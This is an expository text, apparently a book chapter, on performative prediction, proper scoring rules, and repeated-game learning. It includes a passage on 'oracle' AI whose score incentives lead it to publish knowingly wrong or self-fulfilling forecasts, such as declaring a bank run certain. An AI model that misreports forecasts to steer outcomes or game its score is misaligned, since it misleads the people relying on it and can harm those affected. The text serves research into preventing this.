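Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms on this problem for 100,000 steps each, and all four scored below zero. PPO scored −0.24, and the other three scored between −0.45 and −0.50, close to the result of always pressing. The agent can't tell from what it sees in an empty room that the reward there depends on what it would do with a button.

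One measure of an agent's self-reflection is its average score over all suitably well-behaved extended environments that a computer could run, with simpler environments given more weight. No one can compute this number exactly, and it depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. It can also differ between two agents that would behave identically in every ordinary environment, because rewards in an extended environment can depend on what an agent would do after an action it would never take.

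Alexander and colleagues use that possibility in a trick they call a *reality check*. The modified agent checks whether it would have taken the acts recorded in its history. If not, it concludes that the situation isn't real and repeats its first act forever. Its behavior in real situations doesn't change, but its simulated copies become very easy to predict. Alexander and colleagues combined a standard pole-balancing task with an environment that penalizes the agent for acting differently than it would have if all its past rewards had been zero. The reality check clearly improved the scores of both algorithms they tried, over 10,000 episodes and ten repetitions. It also helped when the environment compared the agent with a copy that learned half as fast.

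This probably doesn't make an agent more self-reflective in the sense that Newcomb's problem calls for. The modified agent does better because its copies freeze, and it needn't understand that anyone is simulating it. The reality check also doesn't help with the Tempting Button. The agent really could be in a room with a button, so its copy presses the button just as the agent would.

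## Forecasts that change what they forecast

In Newcomb's problem, someone else predicts what the agent will do. When the agent is a forecaster, it makes the prediction and other people react to it. A forecast about people can change what they do, unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't change the weather.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give examples of *self-fulfilling* and *self-defeating* forecasts. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, and the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. Acting on the forecast helps to make it true. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it up, which makes the forecast wrong.

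Suppose a traffic service publishes the probability p that a certain bridge will jam tomorrow morning. The higher the number, the more drivers take another route, so the actual probability of a jam is

f(p) = 0.85 − 0.5p

If the service publishes 60%, the probability becomes 55%. If it publishes 55% instead, the probability becomes 57.5%. Could the service publish any number that would be right? If so, could it find that number, and would a service paid for accuracy want to publish it?

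### Can a public forecast be correct?

Oskar Morgenstern, later von Neumann's co-author, objected to economic forecasting in a 1928 book. As Walter Friedman recounts in *Fortune Tellers* (2014), Morgenstern worked on the book at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service was using a set of curves to forecast business conditions. He thought the economy was too complex to show the regular patterns these forecasters were looking for. He also argued more generally that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure." If a forecaster tries to allow for these reactions, people will react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end, as when Holmes and Moriarty try to outguess each other. Morgenstern thought this problem affected all predictions about society but not predictions about nature.

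The bridge example only seems to support him, because its endless chain of reactions has a limit. Publishing a 60% probability of a jam makes the actual probability 55%, publishing 55% makes it 57.5%, and publishing 57.5% makes it 56.25%, so each correction is half the size of the last. The limit is the solution to p = 0.85 − 0.5p, which is 0.85/1.5, or about 56.7%. If the service publishes that number, the probability of a jam really is 56.7%.

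*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguishes private predictions, which nobody else sees, from public ones, and shows that a public prediction can be correct even when people react to it. Let R(P) be the price that results when a forecaster publishes the price P. If R is continuous and its values stay within fixed bounds, then by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some P satisfies R(P) = P. Herbert Simon published a similar result the same year, applying the theorem to election polls, which may draw voters toward the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or toward the one who is behind (an underdog effect).

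Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction. But Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that computing the correct P requires knowing R, which depends on how far people believe the forecast. Suppose the service expects drivers to react only half as strongly as they actually do, and so takes the probability of a jam to be 0.85 − 0.25p. It would publish a forecast of 68%, but the drivers' actual reaction would lower the probability to 51%.

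In Palacio-Vera's own model, two kinds of people revise their expectations after each forecast error. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If a significant share of the group are hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe the forecast. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public prediction can come true even when no correct private prediction is possible, because people confirm the forecast by acting on it.

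There can also be several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. The higher the number, the more readers withdraw their money, and the actual probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The newspaper's forecast would be correct whether it published 10%, 60% or 90%. Accuracy therefore gives it no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, although the bank's customers would surely prefer 10%.

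If the response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a city bans trucks from a bridge whenever the forecast probability of a traffic jam is above 50%, and the actual probability is 40% with the ban and 60% without it. Every forecast up to 50% is then too low, and every higher one is too high.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy in which people trade under uncertainty and a forecaster makes a prediction from data about the economy. The prediction has to be correct only in a statistical sense. Jordan showed that even then, a correct prediction may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. So Morgenstern was wrong that a public forecast must fail, but Grunberg and Modigliani's reassurance doesn't extend to every economy.

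### Stable and optimal models

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that a correct forecast exists but did not say how to find one. In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt took up that problem in machine learning with a framework they called *performative prediction*. It replaces the single number being forecast with a predictive model with parameters θ, such as a formula a bank uses to turn applicants' financial records into default risks. It replaces the response function with a map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when the forecaster uses θ. Applicants might change their payment habits to suit the formula, for example, or default more often because a high predicted risk has raised their interest rate.

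Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the average error, or *loss*, of model θ on the data that model φ brings about. Then

- θ is *performatively stable* if no other model θ′ has a lower Risk(θ′, D(θ)).
- θ is *performatively optimal* if no other model θ′ has a lower Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) than Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A stable model is the self-consistent policy again, and an optimal model is the best policy, with V(p, r) as the negative of the risk. A decision theorist would call a stable model ratifiable. An optimal model never has a higher risk than a stable one, but Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that neither property implies the other.

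Checking that a model is stable is much easier than checking that it is optimal. To check stability, the forecaster collects data while using the model, fits a new model to them, and sees whether the new one does any better. Checking optimality requires knowing how people would respond to models that nobody has tried. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected while using a stable model give the forecaster no reason to change the model, even if a much better one exists.

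They also distinguish two ways to lower the risk. A forecaster can fit the present data better, which they call learning, or move the data to where prediction is easier, which they call steering. Suppose the traffic service's loss is the squared error, (1 − p)² if the bridge jams and p² if it doesn't. Publishing 60% gives an average loss of 0.25, and publishing 55% gives 0.245. Half of this improvement comes from learning, since forecasting 55% instead of 60% would lower the loss to 0.2475 even if the probability of a jam stayed at 55%. The other half comes from steering. The lower forecast brings more drivers onto the bridge and raises the probability of a jam to 57.5%, which is further from an even chance and so slightly easier to predict.

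### Searching for a stable model

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. They fit a model to the latest data, use it for a while, and then fit a new one to the data that have come in since. For the bridge, this produces the sequence 60%, 55%, 57.5%, 56.25% and so on, with each step halving the distance to 56.7%.

Perdomo and colleagues found a general condition under which retraining works. It depends on three numbers:

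- ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model.
- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the data.
- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward as the model moves away from its best value.

If ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by ρ or less. For the bridge, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so ρ is 0.5.

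Retraining can go wrong even in a simple problem if the outcome jumps in response to the forecast. Suppose a forecaster publishes a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. After publishing 0, the forecaster sees a 1 and publishes 1. The next outcome is 0, so the forecaster publishes 0 again, and the cycle repeats forever. No other forecast is stable either. With squared error, the optimal forecast is 1/2, with a loss of 0.25, but publishing it always produces a 1, so retraining would move the forecaster away from it. Such jumps occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention public schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so the actual chance changes abruptly at the cutoff.

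With a smooth response, a stable model can exist and still be very hard to find. If the forecast is a single number, such as the probability of a jam, the service could find a stable one by publishing a guess, seeing whether jams turn out to be more or less frequent than that, and repeatedly halving the range where the answer must lie. This method doesn't extend to models with many parameters. For those, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even one stable model is *PPAD-complete* once ρ exceeds 1 by a small margin.

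PPAD is a class of problems that are certain to have a solution, typically because a fixed-point theorem guarantees one without providing a fast way to find it. Finding a Nash equilibrium is one of these problems. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class. So a fast method for finding stable models would also make it possible to find Nash equilibria quickly, which computer scientists doubt can be done.

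The proof turns a fixed-point problem into a forecasting problem. Take a function T whose fixed point is hard to find. Suppose that when the forecaster uses model x, the data settle at the point

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x)

and that the model that best fits data at a given point is that point itself. A stable model must then satisfy x = g(x), which is true exactly when x = T(x). Anyone who finds the stable model has therefore found the fixed point of T. If λ is small, the data move almost one for one with the model, so ρ is only slightly above 1. The catch is that a small λ also makes every model look nearly stable, so the forecaster has to search more precisely.

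How far ρ must exceed 1 before the problem becomes hard depends on how much error the forecaster can accept. With an allowed error of 0.001 on Anagnostides and colleagues' measure, the problem is PPAD-hard for ρ of about 1.07, even if the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly. They also give a fast algorithm for ρ extremely close to 1, where plain retraining becomes very slow. For larger ρ, a forecaster who can learn only by retraining may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially, no matter how they choose which models to try.

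Looking for an optimal model instead doesn't avoid the difficulty. Anagnostides and colleagues consider classifiers, such as a bank's rule for granting loans, whose subjects change their records to get a better result. Earlier work had shown that finding the best such classifier is intractable in general. They prove that even finding one that can't be improved by changing a single label is probably hard.

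### Randomizing over models

Farina and Perdomo avoid these obstacles by letting the forecaster choose a model at random from a list. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

The list comes from a *no-regret* learner. Regret here is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same outcomes. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks toward zero whatever the outcomes, even if an adversary chooses each one after seeing the learner's latest model. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes is one such method.

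Farina and Perdomo prove that, if a no-regret learner runs for T rounds, an equal mixture of its T models is stable up to an error of its regret divided by T. To see why, compare the mixture with any fixed model. The difference in their average loss has two parts:

- The first part is the difference on the outcomes that actually occurred. This is at most the regret per round, by the definition of regret.
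- The second part is the luck of the draw, meaning the gap between those outcomes and what each model should have expected to cause. This averages out to zero, because each outcome is a fair draw from the distribution that the current model induces.

The argument doesn't depend on how people respond to forecasts. It still holds if people react abruptly or react to the whole history of forecasts, or if several forecasters influence the same outcomes, as competing navigation apps do.

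In the example where retraining alternates between 0 and 1, it is enough to retrain on all past data instead of only the latest. The forecaster then publishes the average of the outcomes so far. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, which approach 1/2. By Farina and Perdomo's bound, after 1,000 rounds no fixed forecast would beat the mixture by more than about 0.008. Here the mixture also approaches the optimal forecast, which doesn't happen in general.

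This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because a stable mixture is an easier target than a single stable model. In the example, the outcome is always 1 when the forecaster publishes exactly 1/2 and always 0 when the number is slightly higher. A forecaster who kept separate records for the two cases would want to change both forecasts. The mixture is stable only when the data from both cases are pooled. Similarly, uncoupled players in games can't always reach a Nash equilibrium but can reach a correlated one.

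### A calibrated forecaster who explains nothing

Another common standard for forecasts is *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens on 70% of the occasions when they publish 70%, and likewise for every other number. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who may randomize can always get as close to calibrated as desired, when forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the information the forecasts are based on. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n over n rounds. This is a more practical answer to Morgenstern than a fixed-point theorem, since the forecaster doesn't need to know how people respond, and the response needn't be continuous.

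One method that achieves this comes from the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues. For each number p that the forecaster might publish, the method adds up the past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to occasions when the forecast was close to p and the circumstances were similar. A positive total means that forecasts like p have been too low. The forecaster publishes a number for which the total is zero. If the total is positive at p = 1, the forecaster publishes 1, and if it is negative at p = 0, the forecaster publishes 0. Whatever happens next, the new error can't push the accumulated error further in its existing direction, so the accumulated error grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds.

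But a calibrated forecaster may be useless. In Perdomo's example, the probability of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. Suppose a forecaster tosses a coin to choose between publishing 50% and publishing slightly more than 50%. The event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49% of the time after the second. Overall it happens 50% of the time, so the forecaster passes any calibration test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike.

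The forecasts are nevertheless worthless as predictions. They hardly vary, so they explain none of the variance in the outcomes. Their average squared error is 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% for a coin toss and about as high as a calibrated forecaster's error can be. If the forecaster published 0% instead, the event would happen only 1% of the time, and the average squared error would be 0.01.

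When forecasts don't affect outcomes, a forecaster with no information about individual cases can do no better than to publish the event's overall frequency. Here that frequency depends on the forecast, and calibration gives the forecaster no reason to choose one frequency over another. Perdomo shows that a suitably calibrated forecaster is also performatively stable under squared error, so stability doesn't give them a reason either.

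Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should sometimes steer outcomes. That is reasonable when a forecast can help prevent a student from dropping out of school. But a forecaster who steers only to be accurate has no reason to prefer preventing the dropout to making it certain.

### What a forecaster paid for accuracy publishes

A *scoring rule* assigns a score to a forecast based on the outcome. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for publishing p when the true probability is q. The rule is *proper* if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q, so forecasters cannot raise their expected score by publishing something other than their belief. It is *strictly proper* if every forecast other than q has a lower expected score.

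The logarithmic score, log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't, is strictly proper. So is the quadratic score, which for an event that either happens or doesn't is 1 minus twice the squared error. The expected squared error is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If q is fixed, the forecaster can change only the second term, and publishing p = q makes it zero. But when q depends on p, the forecaster can also influence the first term. The errors for the bridge are as follows.

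| Published forecast p | Actual probability q | q(1 − q) | (p − q)² | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 0.2475 | 0.0025 | 0.2500 |
| 56.7% | 56.7% | 0.2456 | 0 | 0.2456 |
| 55% | 57.5% | 0.2444 | 0.0006 | 0.2450 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.2400 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |

The quadratic score is highest when the service forecasts a 55% chance of a jam, but the true probability is then 57.5%. The service knows its forecast is wrong and publishes it anyway, because the lower number makes a jam slightly more predictable. The logarithmic score also peaks at about 55%.

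The distortion can be far larger when forecasts are self-fulfilling. Suppose the probability of an event is 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the forecast, so an honest forecast would be 60%. The expected squared error is then 0.3 − 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 1. A forecaster who minimizes this error therefore declares the event certain, which raises its probability to 80%.

In the bank run example, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected squared error of 0.09. Forecasting a run with certainty makes one 94.6% likely and has an expected squared error of 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. A newspaper that cared only about its score would therefore forecast a certain run and probably bring down the bank.

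Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a forecast affects its outcome, the correct forecast is typically not the one that scores best. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any forecast strictly between the extremes, they can construct a response of the outcome to the forecast for which that forecast is the only correct one, yet another scores higher. The response can be one in which the outcome moves less than the forecast does. They also prove that if a smooth response is drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between the extremes is both correct and optimal.

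This follows from the formula for squared error. Near a correct forecast, the penalty for a small misreport is very small because it depends on the square of the error. The gain from making the event more predictable is proportional to the misreport itself, so it exceeds the penalty when the misreport is small enough. This proportional gain is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if a small change in the event's probability wouldn't affect the score an honest forecaster expects. With the quadratic score, the second condition holds only at 50%.

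### Can a better scoring rule help?

How far an optimal forecast strays from the truth depends on the scoring rule as well as on the response. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p. For an event that either happens or doesn't, an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

f(p) − p = −f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p)

The first factor on the right is the strength of the response, and the second depends only on the scoring rule. For the quadratic score, G′/G″ = p − 1/2, so the error is at most the strength of the response times the forecast's distance from 50%. For the bridge, this bound is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 percentage points, exactly the gap between 55% and 57.5%.

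The error can be made small everywhere by a rule for which G′ is small compared with G″. If G′(p) = exp(Kp), the ratio G′/G″ is 1/K for every p. With K = 50, the service would publish 56% and the probability of a jam would be 57%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind can make the error arbitrarily small, as long as there are two outcomes and a known limit on the strength of the response.

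Exponential rules make some forecasts matter far more than others. With K = 50, the penalty for a small misreport is more than 4,000 times as large when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A sponsor might have to pay a human expert millions of dollars in one range and a few cents in another, and an AI system trained on such a rule might hardly learn to predict well where the penalties are small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such an accuracy guarantee has this defect. The disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

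The rule also leaves the forecaster with a preference among correct forecasts. In the bank run example, an exponential rule that gives higher scores at higher probabilities would favor a forecast close to 90%. The sponsor could reverse the rule to favor low probabilities, but would have to know in advance that a run is the worse outcome.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Under every such rule, some response of a given strength causes an error above a certain size. For weak responses, that size is at least proportional to their strength.

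Oesterheld and colleagues simulated the quadratic score to measure the errors in simple cases. With two outcomes and a linear response, the worst errors matched their theoretical bound when outcomes moved by up to half as much as the forecast. They then drew 1,000 random linear responses for forecasts with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished within the time limit. In those runs, the optimal forecast was on average 0.10 from the true probabilities, about the distance produced by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another, and 0.15 from the correct forecast. The responses were arbitrary, so errors in real forecasts could be larger or smaller, but the results suggest that the problem doesn't depend on finely tuned examples.

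### Training that leads to honest forecasts

A forecaster who treats the response as given will publish an honest number. They choose p to maximize V(p, r) with r fixed, then update r. With a strictly proper score, the best p for a fixed r is f(r), so the process can settle only where p = f(p). In this setting, a forecast is therefore performatively stable exactly when it is honest.

Oesterheld and colleagues discuss several procedures that work this way. One is retraining, which takes the traffic service's forecast to 56.7%. Another is repeated gradient descent, which adjusts the forecast a little at a time. When the forecast is 55%, jams happen 57.5% of the time, so on average each adjustment raises the forecast. A learner that also accounted for its forecast's effect on drivers would stay at 55%.

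No-regret learners also end up making nearly honest forecasts if regret compares their score with what other forecasts would have scored on the same outcomes. Prediction markets do too when each trader has little influence, because a trader who can't move the published price enough to affect the event has nothing to gain by trying.

This research grew partly out of proposals for "oracle" AI, a system that would make forecasts but not act on goals of its own. An oracle trained to maximize its score would have an incentive to influence the world through its forecasts. Earlier work mostly tried to prevent this by having the oracle predict what would happen in circumstances that its answer couldn't affect. For the bridge, the oracle might forecast the probability of a jam on a day when the service publishes nothing. This would keep the oracle from using its forecast to influence traffic, but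 the forecast would be wrong on any day when drivers could read it.

Training an oracle toward a stable forecast keeps the forecast correct after people have read it, but does not favor one correct forecast over another. The final forecast therefore depends on the starting one. In the bank run example, retraining from 55% leads to 10%, while retraining from 65% leads to 90%.

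## Agents that must predict each other

When two agents each act on a forecast of the other, each has to predict a choice that depends on the other's prediction. This differs from the case of a traffic service, where drivers react to the forecast but don't try to predict what the service will do.

### Holmes and Moriarty

Morgenstern's favorite example came from an Arthur Conan Doyle story. Sherlock Holmes boards a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent. As it pulls out, he sees Professor Moriarty on the platform. Moriarty wants to kill him and can hire a special train to overtake him. Holmes's train stops once on the way, at Canterbury. Each man must choose a station without knowing the other's choice, and Holmes dies if they choose the same one.

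In a 1935 essay on perfect foresight, Morgenstern argued that no amount of intelligence can settle which station each man should choose. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, he will go there too. Holmes can foresee this and get off at Canterbury, Moriarty can foresee that, and so on. Each correction goes all the way from one station to the other, so the chain of reactions has no limit, unlike in the bridge example, where each correction was half the size of the last. Morgenstern concluded that the chain can end only by "an arbitrary act."

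Nine years later, he and von Neumann treated the chase as a game. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces their payoffs for Moriarty, which Holmes tries to keep as low as possible:

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty gets off at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

If Holmes goes to Dover with probability *h*, Moriarty expects 100h from Dover and 100 − 150h from Canterbury. These are equal at h = 0.4. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability *m*, Holmes expects to lose 150m − 50 by going there and 100 − 100m by getting off at Canterbury. These are equal at m = 0.6. So in equilibrium Moriarty goes to Dover 60% of the time and Holmes gets off at Canterbury 60% of the time. Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6), and Holmes reaches the Continent 16% of the time. The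 other 36% of the time, Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, which is what happens in the story.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in a footnote that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves London. Carter objects that this confuses the odds before the journey with its result, since Holmes will end up either alive or dead and should play the game out. The remark was probably a joke. Still, Morgenstern had suggested in 1928 that the trip was unnecessary because one could determine the loser in advance, whereas the 1944 solution gives only the odds.

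The solution also doesn't explain why either man would randomize. If Holmes goes to Dover 40% of the time, Moriarty's expected payoff is 40 at either station, and therefore for any mixture of the two. His own payoffs give him no reason to go to Dover 60% of the time, which is the probability that makes Holmes indifferent between the stations.

One can defend the mixture as a precaution, because it gives Moriarty an average of 40 even if Holmes discovers his odds, whereas a definite plan to go to Dover would give him 0 if Holmes discovered it. That is a good reason to mix if Moriarty has no idea what Holmes will do, but not if he has a forecast and wants the highest average. If he thinks Holmes is 41% likely to go to Dover, then going to Dover gives him an average of 41 and Canterbury 38.5, so he should go to Dover for certain. The equilibrium identifies the one pair of forecasts that could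 both be right, but it doesn't explain why two people who held them would act in a way that made them right.

### Why two deterministic agents can't both be right

Matching pennies has the same structure with simpler numbers. Suppose Ann wins if the two coins match and Ben wins if they differ. Each predicts the other's coin and plays the best response without randomizing, so Ann shows the side she expects Ben to show, and Ben shows the opposite of the side he expects from Ann.

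The coins match if Ann's prediction is right and differ if Ben's is, so exactly one of them is right in every round, and that player wins. This is true no matter how clever they are or how long they have watched each other.

Reasoning of this kind is known as a *diagonal argument*. The mathematician Georg Cantor used one to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Take the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on, and change each of them. The result differs from every sequence on the list. In the same way, given any list of rules for predicting Ben, he can do the opposite of what the first rule predicts in round 1, the opposite of what the second predicts in round 2, and so on, and every rule on the list will fail at least once. If Ben knows which rule Ann uses and can run it himself, he can make it fail in every round. (The next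 section deals with agents that run each other's code.)

The contradiction disappears if the players may randomize and "predict" means to forecast the other's probabilities, as it does in the rest of this section. If Ann and Ben both toss fair coins and both forecast 50%, both forecasts are correct and neither can gain by doing anything else. But Ann and Ben still need a way to arrive at those forecasts and a reason to toss the coins.

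### Learning to predict

Agents might learn to predict each other from experience. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat the same game forever and see everything everyone does. A player's policy gives the probability of each act after each possible history of play. Each player starts with a prior over the policies the others might follow, updates it by Bayes's rule, and maximizes expected payoff given those beliefs, with later payoffs counting for less. Players know their own payoffs but needn't know anyone else's or assume the others are rational.

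The theorem holds if each player's prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the policies the others actually follow. The players then learn to predict one another, and their play eventually comes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer need only a weaker condition, *absolute continuity*, which requires each player's beliefs to give positive probability to any event that has positive probability under the actual policies. Sandroni (2000), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, later gave conditions that are both necessary and sufficient.

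A grain of truth in Ann's prior limits how badly she can predict Ben over the whole game. If her prior gives weight w to Ben's actual policy, then the probability she assigns to any history is at least w times the true probability. Her total logarithmic score can therefore never fall more than ln(1/w) behind that of someone who knew Ben's policy from the start, no matter how long they play. If w is one in a million, this limit is 13.8. When Ben chooses between two acts each round, a forecast that misses the true probability by ten percentage points or more lowers Ann's score relative to that person's by at least 0.02 on average, so she should expect at most about 690 such rounds in an endless game. If w is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, she should expect at most about 35,000.

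Once the forecasts are accurate, each player responds optimally to roughly what the others are doing, as an equilibrium requires. These players are uncoupled in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense, because they don't use one another's payoffs. But the 2003 impossibility theorem doesn't apply to them, since they remember the whole history of play, not just the current strategies.

### The grain-of-truth problem

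The condition is hard to meet. Ben's actual policy is his best response to his own beliefs, so for Ann's prior to include it, the prior must cover best responses to beliefs like Ben's. The same requirement applies to Ben's prior about Ann. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a reasonably large set of policies that also contains the best responses to priors over that set.

Some small sets of policies give players a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes one for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each policy in the set cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One of the policies never defects first. A player who is sure the opponent follows one of these policies does best to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect forever. That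 policy is also in the set, so two such players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or both defecting from some round on.

Adding a single policy can spoil this. Tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose Ann thinks Ben will probably start defecting permanently but may be playing tit for tat. Her best plan can be to defect once, then return to cooperating if he turns out to be using tit for tat. No policy in the enlarged set does that. Leike and colleagues say this is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it is learning about. AIXI has the same problem, since none of the environments it considers could contain another AIXI.

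In matching pennies, even a natural prior fails. Suppose Ann and Ben each believe that the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and initially consider every bias equally likely. After Ben has shown heads in 52 of 100 rounds, Ann's forecast of heads is 53/102, or about 52%. She wants to match him, so she shows heads for certain. If Ann has shown heads 49 times, Ben's forecast of heads is about 49%. He wants to mismatch, so he also shows heads for certain. Both forecasts are badly wrong, because they are close to 50% when both players are certain to show heads. Neither prior contains a grain of truth, because neither player is tossing a coin.

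### Nachbar's impossibility result

The economist John Nachbar showed that this conflict is very general. His *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) proves that in many repeated games, if players maximize their payoffs given diverse enough beliefs, each chooses a policy that the other was certain they wouldn't choose. His *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) extends the result to a large class of games.

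Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, set out the assumptions. No player may have an act that is at least as good as every other act whatever the opponent does. This excludes the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who don't randomize must also be able to guarantee themselves more by choosing after they see the opponent's act than by choosing before. Matching pennies qualifies, because whoever shows a coin first loses. In such games, no set of policies has all of the following properties:

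- **Learnability.** Each player learns to predict the other.
- **Caution and symmetry.** Making a simple change to a policy, such as swapping the names of the acts, gives another policy in the set.
- **Purity.** For every policy that randomizes, the set also contains a deterministic policy that only ever picks acts to which the first gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- **Consistency.** Each player always has a policy in the set that is at least nearly a best response.

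A version of the diagonal argument shows why these conditions conflict in matching pennies. Suppose Ann has a best response in the set. If it randomizes, all the acts it might pick are equally good for her, so a deterministic version is just as good, and by purity the set contains one. Call it *s*. By symmetry, the set also contains the policy that always shows the opposite of what *s* shows. If Ben followed that policy, by learnability Ann would come to predict it. She would then expect tails from Ben whenever *s* prescribes heads, so she would do better to abandon *s*, which contradicts the assumption that *s* is her best response.

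Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that the learnability condition is too strong. For play to approach equilibrium, players must be able to learn what an optimizing opponent would do, but not every policy in the set. This weaker requirement and the remaining conditions can all hold at once in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers. Norman's main examples are coordination games, where the players, unlike Holmes and Moriarty, gain by predicting each other and have no reason to be unpredictable.

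### Foster and Young's impossibility result

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young describe games in which agents can't avoid the problem by giving up Bayesian learning or finding a better prior, because the theorem holds for any beliefs and learning rules.

In their example, the players of matching pennies buy each other treats. If both coins show heads, Ben buys Ann an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, he buys her a milk shake. If Ann shows heads and Ben tails, she buys him a Coke, and in the opposite case a bag of chips. Each knows their own tastes but not the other's. The general model makes the following assumptions:

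- Each payoff is a known benchmark plus a small random amount from a continuous distribution. Everyone knows the distribution, but only the player concerned knows the amounts. They are independent, and they stay fixed for the whole game.
- The players repeat the game forever and see all of each other's acts.
- After every possible history, each player follows a policy that exactly maximizes expected discounted payoff, given that player's forecast of the other.

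The argument is simplest when the players care only about the current round. If both forecast well, they can't both be about to pick a definite side, by the diagonal argument. So at least one of them, say Ben, must be about to randomize. But a strict maximizer randomizes only if the two sides are exactly equally good. Suppose Ben thinks Ann will show heads with probability 0.127. Then his utilities must satisfy

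0.127 u(buy cone) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink Coke) + 0.873 u(buy shake)

Ben's forecast depends only on his initial beliefs and what he has seen. It can't depend on his own tastes, since Ann doesn't know them and they carry no information about hers. There are finitely many histories of each length, so he has finitely many possible forecasts in any round. He randomizes only if his forecast makes him exactly indifferent between his two actions, and the probability that randomly drawn utilities make him indifferent under any of these forecasts is zero. For example, suppose that buying a treat is worth −1 to Ben, Coke is worth 1 and chips are worth 1.002. He would randomize only if his forecast of heads were exactly 2.002/4.002. So with probability 1 neither player ever randomizes, and in every round at least one of them has a bad forecast.

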